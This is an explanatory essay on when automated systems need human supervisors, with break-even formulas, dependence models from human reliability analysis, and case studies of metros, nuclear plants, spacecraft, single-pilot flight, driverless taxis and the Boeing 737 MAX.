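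Both f and d also change over time. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) tested models for predicting errors in the records of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The models did better when given the agent's recent errors, as one would expect if errors cluster. The analysis was exploratory, and one of its two test sets contained only 52 incidents. If the pattern holds, checking is most useful just after an error.

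People may also be most attentive then, although not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible sign. They resolved 12 of 24 such defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a designer who measured d only right after a failure would badly overestimate it.

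Researchers can measure both sides of the break-even condition if they can run the same events twice. *ReplayRCA* (2026) did this with 87 runs by AI agents, comparing what happened with and without a supervisor's interruption. The two best supervisors prevented a net 29.1 and 27.5 points of damage on the study's scale. Another interrupted 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, but those interruptions changed the outcome by less than one point, so u was high and h was very small. All the supervisors were AI models, so the figures don't measure how well people supervise. The method would work for people in a simulator, where an instructor can reset the scene.

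### What is lost when people leave

So far the machine has been a given, and the choice has been whether to add a supervisor. A designer who removes people from an existing system has a different sum to do. Let a be the rate of harm from human errors that automation would remove, and b the rate of hazards from other sources, such as storms and failing engines, that people used to stop. If the machine or someone else now stops a share s of those hazards, harm falls only if

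a > b(1 − s) + f

The term b(1 − s) covers the hazards that people used to catch and nobody catches now. In another invented example, a = 3, b = 100 and f = 0.5, in events per million hours. If the machine handles 98% of the old hazards, the right-hand side is 2.5, which is below a, so automation makes the system safer. At 95% it is 5.5, which is above a, so automation makes the system less safe. The result therefore depends on a difference of three percentage points in s, but accident records give an estimate of a and hardly any information about b or s.

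Incident records can also be misleading about b. The Flight Safety Foundation describes Australian data on 280 engine-related events over five years, of which 98% were low risk and none injured anyone. The one very high-risk event was Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 flight. All these aircraft had crews aboard who dealt with the engine trouble, so the ratings do not show how many of the 280 events would have stayed low risk with nobody in the cockpit.

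There is good evidence that a is large too. A team from engine and aircraft manufacturers reviewed the most severe engine-related events of 2001 to 2012, and the FAA published its conclusions. The team found that operational factors drove the risk in mature fleets, particularly outside scheduled airline service. Crews had responded badly to malfunctions and mishandled engines that were working properly, and some operators had maintained their engines poorly. Manufacturers have an interest in this conclusion, but it is what one would expect once engines seldom fail. Automation might prevent many of the crew errors, though not the maintenance errors.

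### Why the probabilities do not simply multiply

If a machine misses 40% of hazards and a person misses 20%, it seems that together they should miss 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) uses this calculation to argue that even a mediocre AI assistant can make a laboratory much safer. Engineers apply the same method to whole plants. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) makes a rough first estimate for a plant with four layers of protection. Automatic control fails with probability 0.01, the operator's intervention with 0.1, an automatic safety system with 0.01 and manual shutdown with 0.01. The product is an accident probability of 10⁻⁷.

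Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the probability of another. In the plant, the operator who failed to intervene may also be the person who is supposed to shut it down, looking at the same misleading instruments. Similarly, fog that obscures the view from a car's cameras also obscures it for a remote supervisor watching through them.

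Failures can be linked even when the person and the machine work separately, because some cases are hard for both. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. They write the chance that both miss a cancer as

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

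The covariance measures whether cases that are hard for the person also tend to be hard for the machine. Suppose, for example, that half of all cases are hard. The person misses 35% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones, and the machine misses 70% and 10%. Their average miss rates are still 20% and 40%, but 24.5% of the hard cases and 0.5% of the easy ones get past both. That averages 12.5%, instead of the 8% expected if their misses were independent.

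If the machine's strengths are swapped, so that it misses 10% of the hard cases and 70% of the easy ones, its average is unchanged. Yet the pair now miss only 3.5%, an improvement that testing the machine alone would not reveal. Strigini's team concluded that an algorithm that is especially good at detecting the cancers readers find difficult could be very useful even if it is much worse at detecting most others.

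The calculation still assumes that the machine does not influence the person. But a reader may look at the marks first and pay less attention to unmarked areas. Strigini and colleagues therefore prefer a second model, which separates how often the reader fails when the machine has succeeded from how often the reader fails when the machine has failed. The second figure corresponds to 1 − dr in the harm formula. Using the supervisor's average performance for dr is a mistake, because dr is their performance when the machine is wrong.

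Failures of supposedly different components are often correlated. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls this a robust result, replicated in experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. A person and a machine may well have less in common than two pieces of software do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues this about people who check AI-written software, but accepts that someone has to measure the independence of each pair, and that a badly organised review easily destroys it.

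### The THERP formulas

Nuclear engineers have a rough way to allow for dependence when they have no data. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) presents it as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst starts with k, the chance of an error on a task taken by itself, then judges how strongly the task depends on the one before. Each of five levels of dependence has a formula for the chance of an error given that the previous task failed. The last column assumes that the first task also has an error probability of 0.01.

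| Dependence | Chance of a second error | With k = 0.01 | Chance of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | about 0.06 | about 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | about 0.15 | about 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | about 0.5 | about 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The three middle formulas move the probability of failure about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from k to 1. When k is small, its exact value has little effect on the result. Under high dependence, for example, a supervisor who errs once in a thousand tries and one who errs once in a hundred will both fail about half the time.

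Swain and Guttmann advise assuming more dependence between tasks that are close in time or space, serve the same function, or involve people with similar training and status. In their tax return example, dependence between the work and the check is high if someone checks their sums immediately and in the same order. Adding the columns from bottom to top reduces dependence to low, though the person may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8. If they redo the arithmetic a day later without looking at the first attempt, dependence is close to zero. But if they misunderstood an ambiguous instruction the first time, they will probably misunderstand it again.

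The error can be large. In another of the handbook's examples, a technician adjusts three safety settings with the same test equipment. If the technician had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of getting each setting wrong, the chance of getting all three wrong would be one in a million. But there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance that the technician sets up the test equipment wrongly, which would make all three settings look as if they need changing. The handbook estimates that the technician would become suspicious at the second setting nine times in ten, which leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that all three are wrong.

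For the chemical plant, the same correction, assuming high dependence between the operator's intervention and the manual shutdown, raises the shutdown's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.505 and the accident probability from 10⁻⁷ to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under high dependence, a supervisor of an autonomous system who fails only 1% of the time in ordinary conditions would have a dr of about 0.5, the value that may have looked pessimistic in the first invented case.

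These formulas deserve less trust than their long use suggests. Analysts have used the weights unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the weights never had a documented basis and that the handbook recommended revising them. They estimated the weights from students operating a simulated nuclear plant and got values from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate relied on one or two double failures in at most 16 trials, which is too little data to replace the old weights, but the results suggest that 5% is optimistic. In a 2021 method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts work out how the first human failure changes the context of the actions that follow.

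THERP also deals with successive human tasks. In a valve example, the handbook assumes zero dependence between equipment failures and human failures, which is the dependence that matters for a supervisor. Designers can use the formulas to see how sensitive a safety claim is to dependence, but they should not present the result as a measurement.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared a person, an AI system and the two combined on the same task. It measured differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.

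| Result for the combination | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Against people alone | +0.64 |
| Against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Against the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| Against the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually lowered performance. One experiment used the same interface for two tasks, and its AI was right 73% of the time on both. People alone identified birds with 81% accuracy, and the combination reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and the combination 69%, which was below the AI's accuracy alone.

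The machine made 27 errors per hundred cases in each task. People removed a net 17 of those errors in the bird task. In the hotel review task they added a net four, because their wrong corrections (uh in the harm formula) outnumbered their right ones (fdr). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

The systems studied differ from highly reliable machines under human supervision, so they do not show that a supervisor of such a machine must do harm. In over 95% of them, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is closer to approving each action than to watching a machine and stepping in when it fails. The machines also erred often, whereas the supervisor of a highly reliable machine may wait months for a dangerous error. This difference matters because the frequency of problems may affect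 how people behave. In the X-ray trial that Strigini's team discuss, the proportion of cancers was far higher than the less than 1% in the screened population, which may well have changed how readers behaved.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it combines missed dangers and false alarms into one number. Cancer researchers usually report them separately. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found that clinicians detected 66% of cancers alone and 79% with AI. They correctly cleared 82% of healthy patients alone and 87% with AI, although the overall improvement was not statistically significant. Vaccaro's team accept that including people may be worthwhile where they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. Their analysis also excludes tasks that either the person or the AI cannot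 do alone, such as rescuing a stranded vehicle.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern much. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) covered 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 results included AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

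Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few for a clear result. The newer evidence is stronger but still correlational, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways. Designers therefore have some reason to give a supervisor the cases people handle better, instead of having them check everything the machine does.

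## Deciding whether the system needs a human supervisor

A designer must decide whether to have a human supervisor before choosing which cases to give them. The break-even condition would settle this if designers knew its quantities, but for a new machine they have to guess most of them. They therefore rely on general arguments about people and machines, and on experience with systems that already run with nobody at the controls.

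### The case for a supervisor

Designers can prepare a machine only for events they have thought of, and even those soon become too many to test. *Three laws good*, a 2018 paper by Cook, Simpson and colleagues at BAE Systems, gives the example of software that steers a vehicle with several control surfaces, such as rudders. If there are eight surfaces and each either works or fails, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. If a surface can also jam to the left or right, each has four states and there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Engineers have to show that the software copes with every combination they claim it can handle. The easiest way to reduce this work is to claim fewer combinations and leave the remaining failures to a person.

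People can sometimes cope with a serious failure by improvising. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without their normal flight controls. With help from an instructor who happened to be aboard, they steered by varying the thrust of the other two engines and reached the runway at Sioux City. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people aboard survived. Cook and colleagues cite this flight and Apollo 13, whose crew used their lunar module as a lifeboat. They add that even if software could be creative, engineers would struggle to verify that ability in advance.

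A machine can also meet a faulty specification perfectly, as the lift with the closing doors did. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 because it reused software from Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different path, which produced a number too large for the old software's format. Cook's team quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks most safety problems with software come from its requirements, not from coding errors. A supervisor can notice that the requirements no longer fit the situation if there is time, but the Ariane 5 flight lasted less than a minute, which was too short.

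Goals can also conflict. An airline crew with a sick passenger may have to choose between the nearest runway and the nearest good hospital, while also considering the several hundred other passengers aboard. Designers can write a rule for this, but they have to decide how to weigh the goals long before anyone knows the passenger's condition, the weather or the fuel remaining.

Someone must also hold authority over the machine. The police need a person who can order a car out of a street, and a court needs a person or company to hold responsible for what the car did. *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) notes that human operators still have the final authority in critical situations in many systems.

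### The case against a supervisor

People react slowly. If a supervisor takes five seconds to notice a hazard and respond, a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 67 metres in that time. People are also inattentive, for the reasons Bainbridge gave. Even advocates of human operators, such as Cook and colleagues, think designers are far too optimistic about people's ability to rescue a failing system.

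Human intervention can turn a minor fault into a disaster. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically when the reactor began to lose cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

Supervisors also cost money. Covering one post around the clock takes about five employees, and a company that needs a supervisor for every driverless taxi saves little by removing the driver.

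One objection is that a system which depends on rescue is unfinished. If designers can write "the operator will intervene" next to a hazard, they are under less pressure to remove it. Cook's team, arguing from the opposite side, criticise the same habit. They call it residualisation because it leaves people with the residue of tasks that Bainbridge described.

### How each side replies

People who favour supervision respond that much of operators' poor performance results from design, and that designers could give operators a better role. They also doubt that anyone can finish designing a machine that works among the public, because people keep changing how they behave.

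Sceptics can reply that the Sioux City story suffers from the same selection problem as accident records. People remember the crew who improvised successfully, but nobody keeps a list of improvisations that made things worse. Engineers can also automate a response once they have seen it. In 1995 NASA landed an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, using software that steered by engine thrust alone. This is a good reply, although pilots had to show the need for such software first.

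The remark about creative software is out of date, because AI systems can now improvise solutions to many problems that nobody prepared them for. Improvisation is still hard to verify, but that is true of people as well; no regulator, for instance, had tested whether the Sioux City crew could fly without hydraulics.

A person can have authority over a system without watching it. For example, a manager who can halt a fleet of cars and is accountable for how it operates may look at any one car only once a year.

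Supporters and opponents of requiring a human supervisor disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different timescales in mind. Opponents are convincing when they doubt that a person can rescue the system within seconds, while supporters are convincing about events that unfold over minutes or days, and about responsibility, which doesn't depend on reacting quickly. Neither case shows that somebody should watch a reliable machine every minute. Systems designed to need no immediate human action are a good test of these conclusions, because people no longer do the tasks that require fast reactions.

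### Unattended metros

Metros have run without staff on board since the early 1980s, beginning with Kobe in Japan and Lille in France. Automatic equipment handles anything that could cause a collision within seconds. Control-centre staff take over within about a minute, and roving staff reach a stopped train later. This works because the track is closed to other traffic and a train can nearly always stop safely.

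Serious accidents have been rare, and three of them show where the remaining risk lies:

- In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people.
- In Yokohama in 2019, a train set off in the wrong direction because of a broken wire and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. The operator put drivers back on the trains until engineers had changed the system.
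- In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an automatic train with 213 passengers collided head-on with an empty one. A driver had taken manual control of the empty train after a fault, and drove it the wrong way.

A control centre could hardly have prevented the Yokohama crash, since the train had only a short distance to go, but someone in the cab might have. In Kuala Lumpur, however, the automatic train was working properly, and the danger came from a person driving in place of the automatic system.

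These cases do not give an accident rate. Directly comparing unattended lines with lines that have drivers would also mislead, because the unattended ones are usually newer and more of them have platform doors, which account for some of any safety advantage.

### Nuclear plants with passive cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so stopping is not enough to make it safe. Older plants remove the heat with powered pumps. The AP1000, an American design now running in China and the United States, can do without them after an accident:

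1. Valves open, using battery power or simply because they have lost power.
2. Water from tanks inside the building flows into the reactor system by gravity, and boils.
3. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel vessel around the reactor, and runs back down.
4. Water from a tank on the roof trickles over the outside of the vessel, and air carries the heat away.

The design needs no operator action and no outside power for 72 hours. After that, someone has to start small pumps to refill the roof tank. Water stored on site lasts until about the seventh day, and then the plant needs outside help.

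Licensed operators still staff the control room day and night. They run the plant in normal conditions. In an accident, they monitor the automatic response, which should work for three days without their help. This removes the pressure under which the Three Mile Island operators made their mistake, but it does not stop anyone from interfering.

The 72-hour figure rests on tests and calculations for the accidents that the designers specified, and it has not been tested in a real accident at an AP1000. Passive cooling can still depend on people knowing how the valves are set, as the Fukushima accident showed in 2011. Natural forces moved water through Reactor 1's cooling system without pumps, but only if the valves were in the right position. Operators had closed a valve to slow the cooling just before the tsunami cut the power, and for hours staff wrongly believed that the system was running.

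### NASA's rule for crewed spacecraft

A spacecraft may lose contact with Earth at a critical moment, and its crew may be unconscious. NASA's *HR-39* therefore requires a crewed system to be capable of autonomously operating any function whose loss would be catastrophic. NASA defines "autonomous" only as independent of Earth, but its guidance also tells engineers to consider an absent or incapacitated crew, in which case the craft must be able to put itself into a safe condition.

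The rule requires the spacecraft to be able to keep the crew alive for as long as the crew and mission control can't supervise it. They still supervise whenever they can, and the same guidance calls for trained operators and a manual that explains each fault and how the system recovers from it. Near the Moon, the link to Earth may be lost for minutes. On the way to Mars, a question and its answer can take up to about 40 minutes even when the link works, so nobody on Earth can help with a fast failure.

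Expensive engineering is mostly what makes this possible. NASA asks for backup systems, continuous fault detection, independent checks and simulations of both normal and abnormal conditions. Tests must exercise all the safety-critical code and show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. NASA can afford this for a small number of critical functions. Doing the same for everything a crew does would be much harder to afford, and the rule doesn't require it.

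In all three systems, the designers have given people more time to respond instead of removing them. People have minutes to respond in a metro and days in a passive reactor. Providing that time is harder in an airliner, because it cannot stop in flight.

### EASA's study of one pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots at their stations in any jet airliner. Manufacturers want to relax this rule during cruise so that one pilot can fly while the other sleeps. According to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*, Airbus and Dassault proposed the idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). At the time, EASA thought limited use was possible from 2027. The industry hoped the change would ease a shortage of pilots.

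EASA commissioned a study of whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots on duty. Dutch and German aerospace research centres did much of the work. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on literature reviews, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey and two simulator experiments, one on sleepiness, fatigue and boredom and the other on emergencies.

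*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the emergencies. Nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. In each crew, the captain left the cockpit to "rest", which meant waiting in a briefing room or at a coffee bar, and the other pilot flew alone. When that pilot called for help, the captain returned within about two minutes, but could only observe and be briefed for the first 15 minutes after the call. This rule allowed for sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking.

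In one scenario, the cabin crew called four times about a passenger who fell ill, lost consciousness, recovered and then had a heart attack. Four pilots called the captain after the cabin crew's first or second call, while the other five waited until the heart attack. Several said that in real life they would hesitate to wake a captain for something that might turn out to be minor, a reluctance the simulator could not reproduce.

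In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed. Most pilots followed the checklists well, helped by an autopilot that kept working, but three rated their mental workload above 8 out of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another warning.

Some mistakes lasted longer. One pilot in the medical scenario chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport. He found the error while explaining his decision to the captain, who had returned. This is an example of an implicit function, because the captain helped to correct the mistake by being someone the pilot had to explain his decision to.

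The captains also found it difficult to sit and watch. Five of the nine did not fully follow the 15-minute rule in the medical scenario, and six did not in the hydraulic scenario. Some pilots wanted to judge for themselves when they were alert enough, but Rutten and colleagues point out that people judge their own sleep inertia badly and that its effects can last up to 35 minutes. A fixed waiting time is safer in theory, but pilots will probably ignore it in an emergency.

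The final report identifies several other things that a second pilot does:

- A colleague notices that a pilot has become incapacitated after about 90 seconds on average, according to one simulation. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors are not yet as dependable, particularly when the pilot is only partly impaired.
- A colleague catches slips. Aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision.
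- A colleague makes it possible to leave the seat. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, and the proposed solo periods last up to two and a half.

EASA concluded that with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". That is weaker than a finding that solo cruise flight is dangerous. No crew in the A350 experiment flew the same emergencies with both pilots present from the start, so nobody knows how many of the errors two pilots would also have made. Nine crews are also too few for statistics, as the researchers acknowledge. However, the captains had not really been asleep, which probably made their return easier than it would be at night over the Atlantic. The manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems they plan to add, so the study could not test them.

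The savings are also uncertain. Rutten, Zon and Roelen found that most of an airline's costs would stay the same, while training and new equipment would cost more. They expected no economic benefit unless regulators also let crews work longer shifts.

The proposal has since stalled. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported the postponement from 2027 to 2030. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the research as complete and the rulemaking task, which has a new title about "smart cockpits", as on hold. EASA wants manufacturers to prove the new technology on flights with two pilots before it considers removing one. That order is sensible because the second pilot can catch errors while everyone learns how often they occur.

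EASA has not generally ruled out machines that operate without people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency's latest AI guidance, from June 2026, covers advanced automation whose human user may be remote or absent.

### The crash record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis, by contrast, have a long record of operating without anyone in the driver's seat. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026. The company calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

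If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 and Waymo had about 185. That is roughly 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 3.8 for human drivers. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash reports and mileage data for the places where it operates, then adjusts it to account for unreported crashes. The adjustment is open to dispute, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. If a third of the estimated human crashes had never happened, Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower than the human rate.

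In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body that US insurers fund, compared about 50 million of Waymo's miles with human driving and found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The results differ between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. The 68% and the 82% come from different mileage and probably different kinds of crash, so they should not be treated as two estimates of the same number.

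Deaths are harder to compare. In the United States, a little over one person dies in a crash for every 100 million miles driven, so average driving over Waymo's distance would lead to about three deaths. With so few expected, even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of how much safer the cars are.

### What a low crash rate leaves open

These figures come from driverless taxis that had human support. Remote assistants responded to requests from the cars, technicians maintained the sensors, and managers suspended the service in storms. The crash rate therefore reflects the cars and this support together. Nobody has published a rate for the cars alone, so the figures don't show that driverless taxis can operate without people.

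Even if human help rarely prevents a crash, it could greatly affect the crash rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that a car asks for help once every thousand miles, or 1,000 times per million miles. The fleet has about 0.7 injury crashes over that distance. If human assistants' answers prevented an injury crash in about one of every 1,500 requests, the rate without them would be double. An observer could watch hundreds of these exchanges without seeing one that prevented a crash.

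The storm closures also affect the comparison, because human drivers' crashes include those of people who drove through the storm, while Waymo's figures leave out the trips it cancelled. People made the decision to cancel those trips, and it was a good one. Injury statistics also omit blocked ambulances and stranded cars, unless someone is hurt and investigators can trace the injury to the car.

The opposite mistake is to treat every request for help as a near miss. When a car stops at an unfamiliar set of traffic cones and requests help finding the open lane, the assistant's answer may shorten the wait without preventing any harm. A company can eliminate requests by letting its cars guess, which would make them look more independent but might make them more dangerous.

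To find out which kind of help the assistants give, a company would need to know what the car would have done without an answer. It could replay recorded requests in a simulator with the answer removed, and count how many end in a crash, a blocked road or a harmless delay. Only the crashes are relevant to whether the car can drive safely by itself, while the blocked roads and delays are relevant to whether it can provide a taxi service.

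### A procedure for deciding

Five questions cover most of the differences between these cases. A designer should ask them about each important hazard, because a system may need a human supervisor for one hazard but not another.

1. **Can the machine reach a safe fallback state by itself, wherever it happens to be?** If it can, a supervisor is needed mainly to get it moving again and look after the people involved. If not, something has to stay in control until the journey ends.
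2. **How fast does harm develop?** Add the time a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. If the total is longer than the time available, the machine must provide the protection. A supervisor may still help afterwards.
3. **How novel are the events?** On a closed track, designers can anticipate most of them. On a public street they can't, so they need a person or software with a proven ability to handle surprises.
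4. **Can the person see more than the machine?** A supervisor who looks through the machine's own cameras shares many of its blind spots. One who can smell smoke or take a call from the police does not.
5. **Can one cause affect many machines at once?** If so, separate supervisors will all be busy at the same moment, and someone needs the authority to act for the whole fleet.

A designer who finds a use for a supervisor still has to check that the person would prevent more harm than they cause. Here are the answers for three systems:

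| | Unattended metro | Driverless taxi | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe fallback state | Stop, or continue to the next station in a fire | Usually stop off the road, but a bad stopping place can endanger others | None in the air, and a runway may be hours away |
| Speed of harm | Seconds for a collision, minutes for a fire | Seconds for a collision, minutes for a flood | Seconds for loss of control, hours for some faults |
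| Novel events | Rare on the track, common among passengers | Common | Rare, but often serious |
| What the person can see | The whole line, and station cameras | Little more of the road, but also weather reports and emergency calls | The sky, the cabin, smells and vibration |
| Causes that affect many machines | Power and signalling failures | Storms, phone outages and software faults | Software faults and closed airports |

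The metro needs a staffed control centre and people who can reach a stopped train quickly, but it does not need a driver or a supervisor on every train. The collision in Kuala Lumpur is a reason to restrict manual driving to cases where something other than the driver prevents a collision.

A person watching each taxi continuously would usually react too late to prevent a crash, and would mostly have the same information as the car. The company should have assistants who respond when a car requests help, and a supervisor with wider information who can pause the fleet or move it out of the way. Somebody also has to be able to reach a car in person. This recommendation depends on the car's ability to stop somewhere safe, so the company would need to revise it before sending cars onto roads with no shoulder.

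An airliner needs pilots aboard, and for now it needs two on duty. In the A350 experiment, the resting pilot could take part about 15 minutes after being called. That is soon enough for a sick passenger or a slow leak, but too late if the only pilot awake collapses and the aircraft cannot fly safely on its own.

Technology could change that answer even if the aircraft got no better at improvising. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020, chooses an airport and lands a small aircraft if the pilot cannot. If an airliner had an equivalent that also worked after a double hydraulic failure, it could fall back on landing itself, and the argument for keeping the second pilot awake would depend mostly on how many mistakes like the Lisbon one a machine could catch.

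## Writing supervision into the design

Designers can decide that an airliner needs pilots without specifying what the pilots must do, how quickly, or with what information. The design then depends on assumptions about these things, which are often optimistic. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart after the designers relied on pilots in this way.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

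The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps in and a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push again five seconds later.

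Boeing's engineers did consider what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four assumptions they made:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
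- Pilots would act immediately to relieve any heavy forces on the controls.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with US regulations and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. According to ThePrint, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a failure within one second and react within three more. Some accounts give three seconds instead of four, apparently because they leave out recognition time.

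On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It was in effect using the pilots as the backup for a single sensor. The classification determines how much protection engineers have to build in. A higher one would have required a more rigorous analysis, which might have exposed the flaws in the design, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

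Boeing tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but the test was too easy. Engineers made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement in flight. The pilots therefore had to deal only with a turning trim wheel, heavier controls and a falling nose. A real sensor fault would also have set off several other warnings.

The Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had assessed only a stabiliser movement lasting three seconds, or 0.81 degrees, and had not considered repeated activations. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had covered the largest movement MCAS could make. Both Lion Air crews who met the fault took about eight seconds to respond, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign,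 Better Pilot Training*. At the 0.27 degrees per second implied by the three-second movement, the stabiliser would have moved about 2.2 degrees by then, nearly three times the 0.81 degrees assessed.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds was too short. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had called the condition "catastrophic". CBS News dates the test to 2012 and reports that the result appeared in six internal documents. Boeing did not report the result to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the rules did not require it to. One trial is weak evidence of how long pilots take on average, but this result was a good reason to run more trials.

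### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning. The captain's speed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's, and the first officer asked a controller what the radar showed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the plane's automated MCAS software pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, but it kept pushing the nose down again, more than 20 times in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few pushes, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

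A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. A third pilot, who was riding in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told them which switches would cut power to the stabiliser's motor. It took them three minutes and 40 seconds to halt MCAS, 55 times the four seconds Boeing had assumed. They survived because the third pilot performed an implicit function, one that no specification called for. Afterwards, the captain reported the warnings to maintenance staff but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

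Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told crews to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same kind of fault, discussed the switches and apparently used them. This was the right procedure, but it came too late to be enough. The aircraft was already out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The recordings suggest that they had turned the power back on by about half a minute before the end. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people aboard died.

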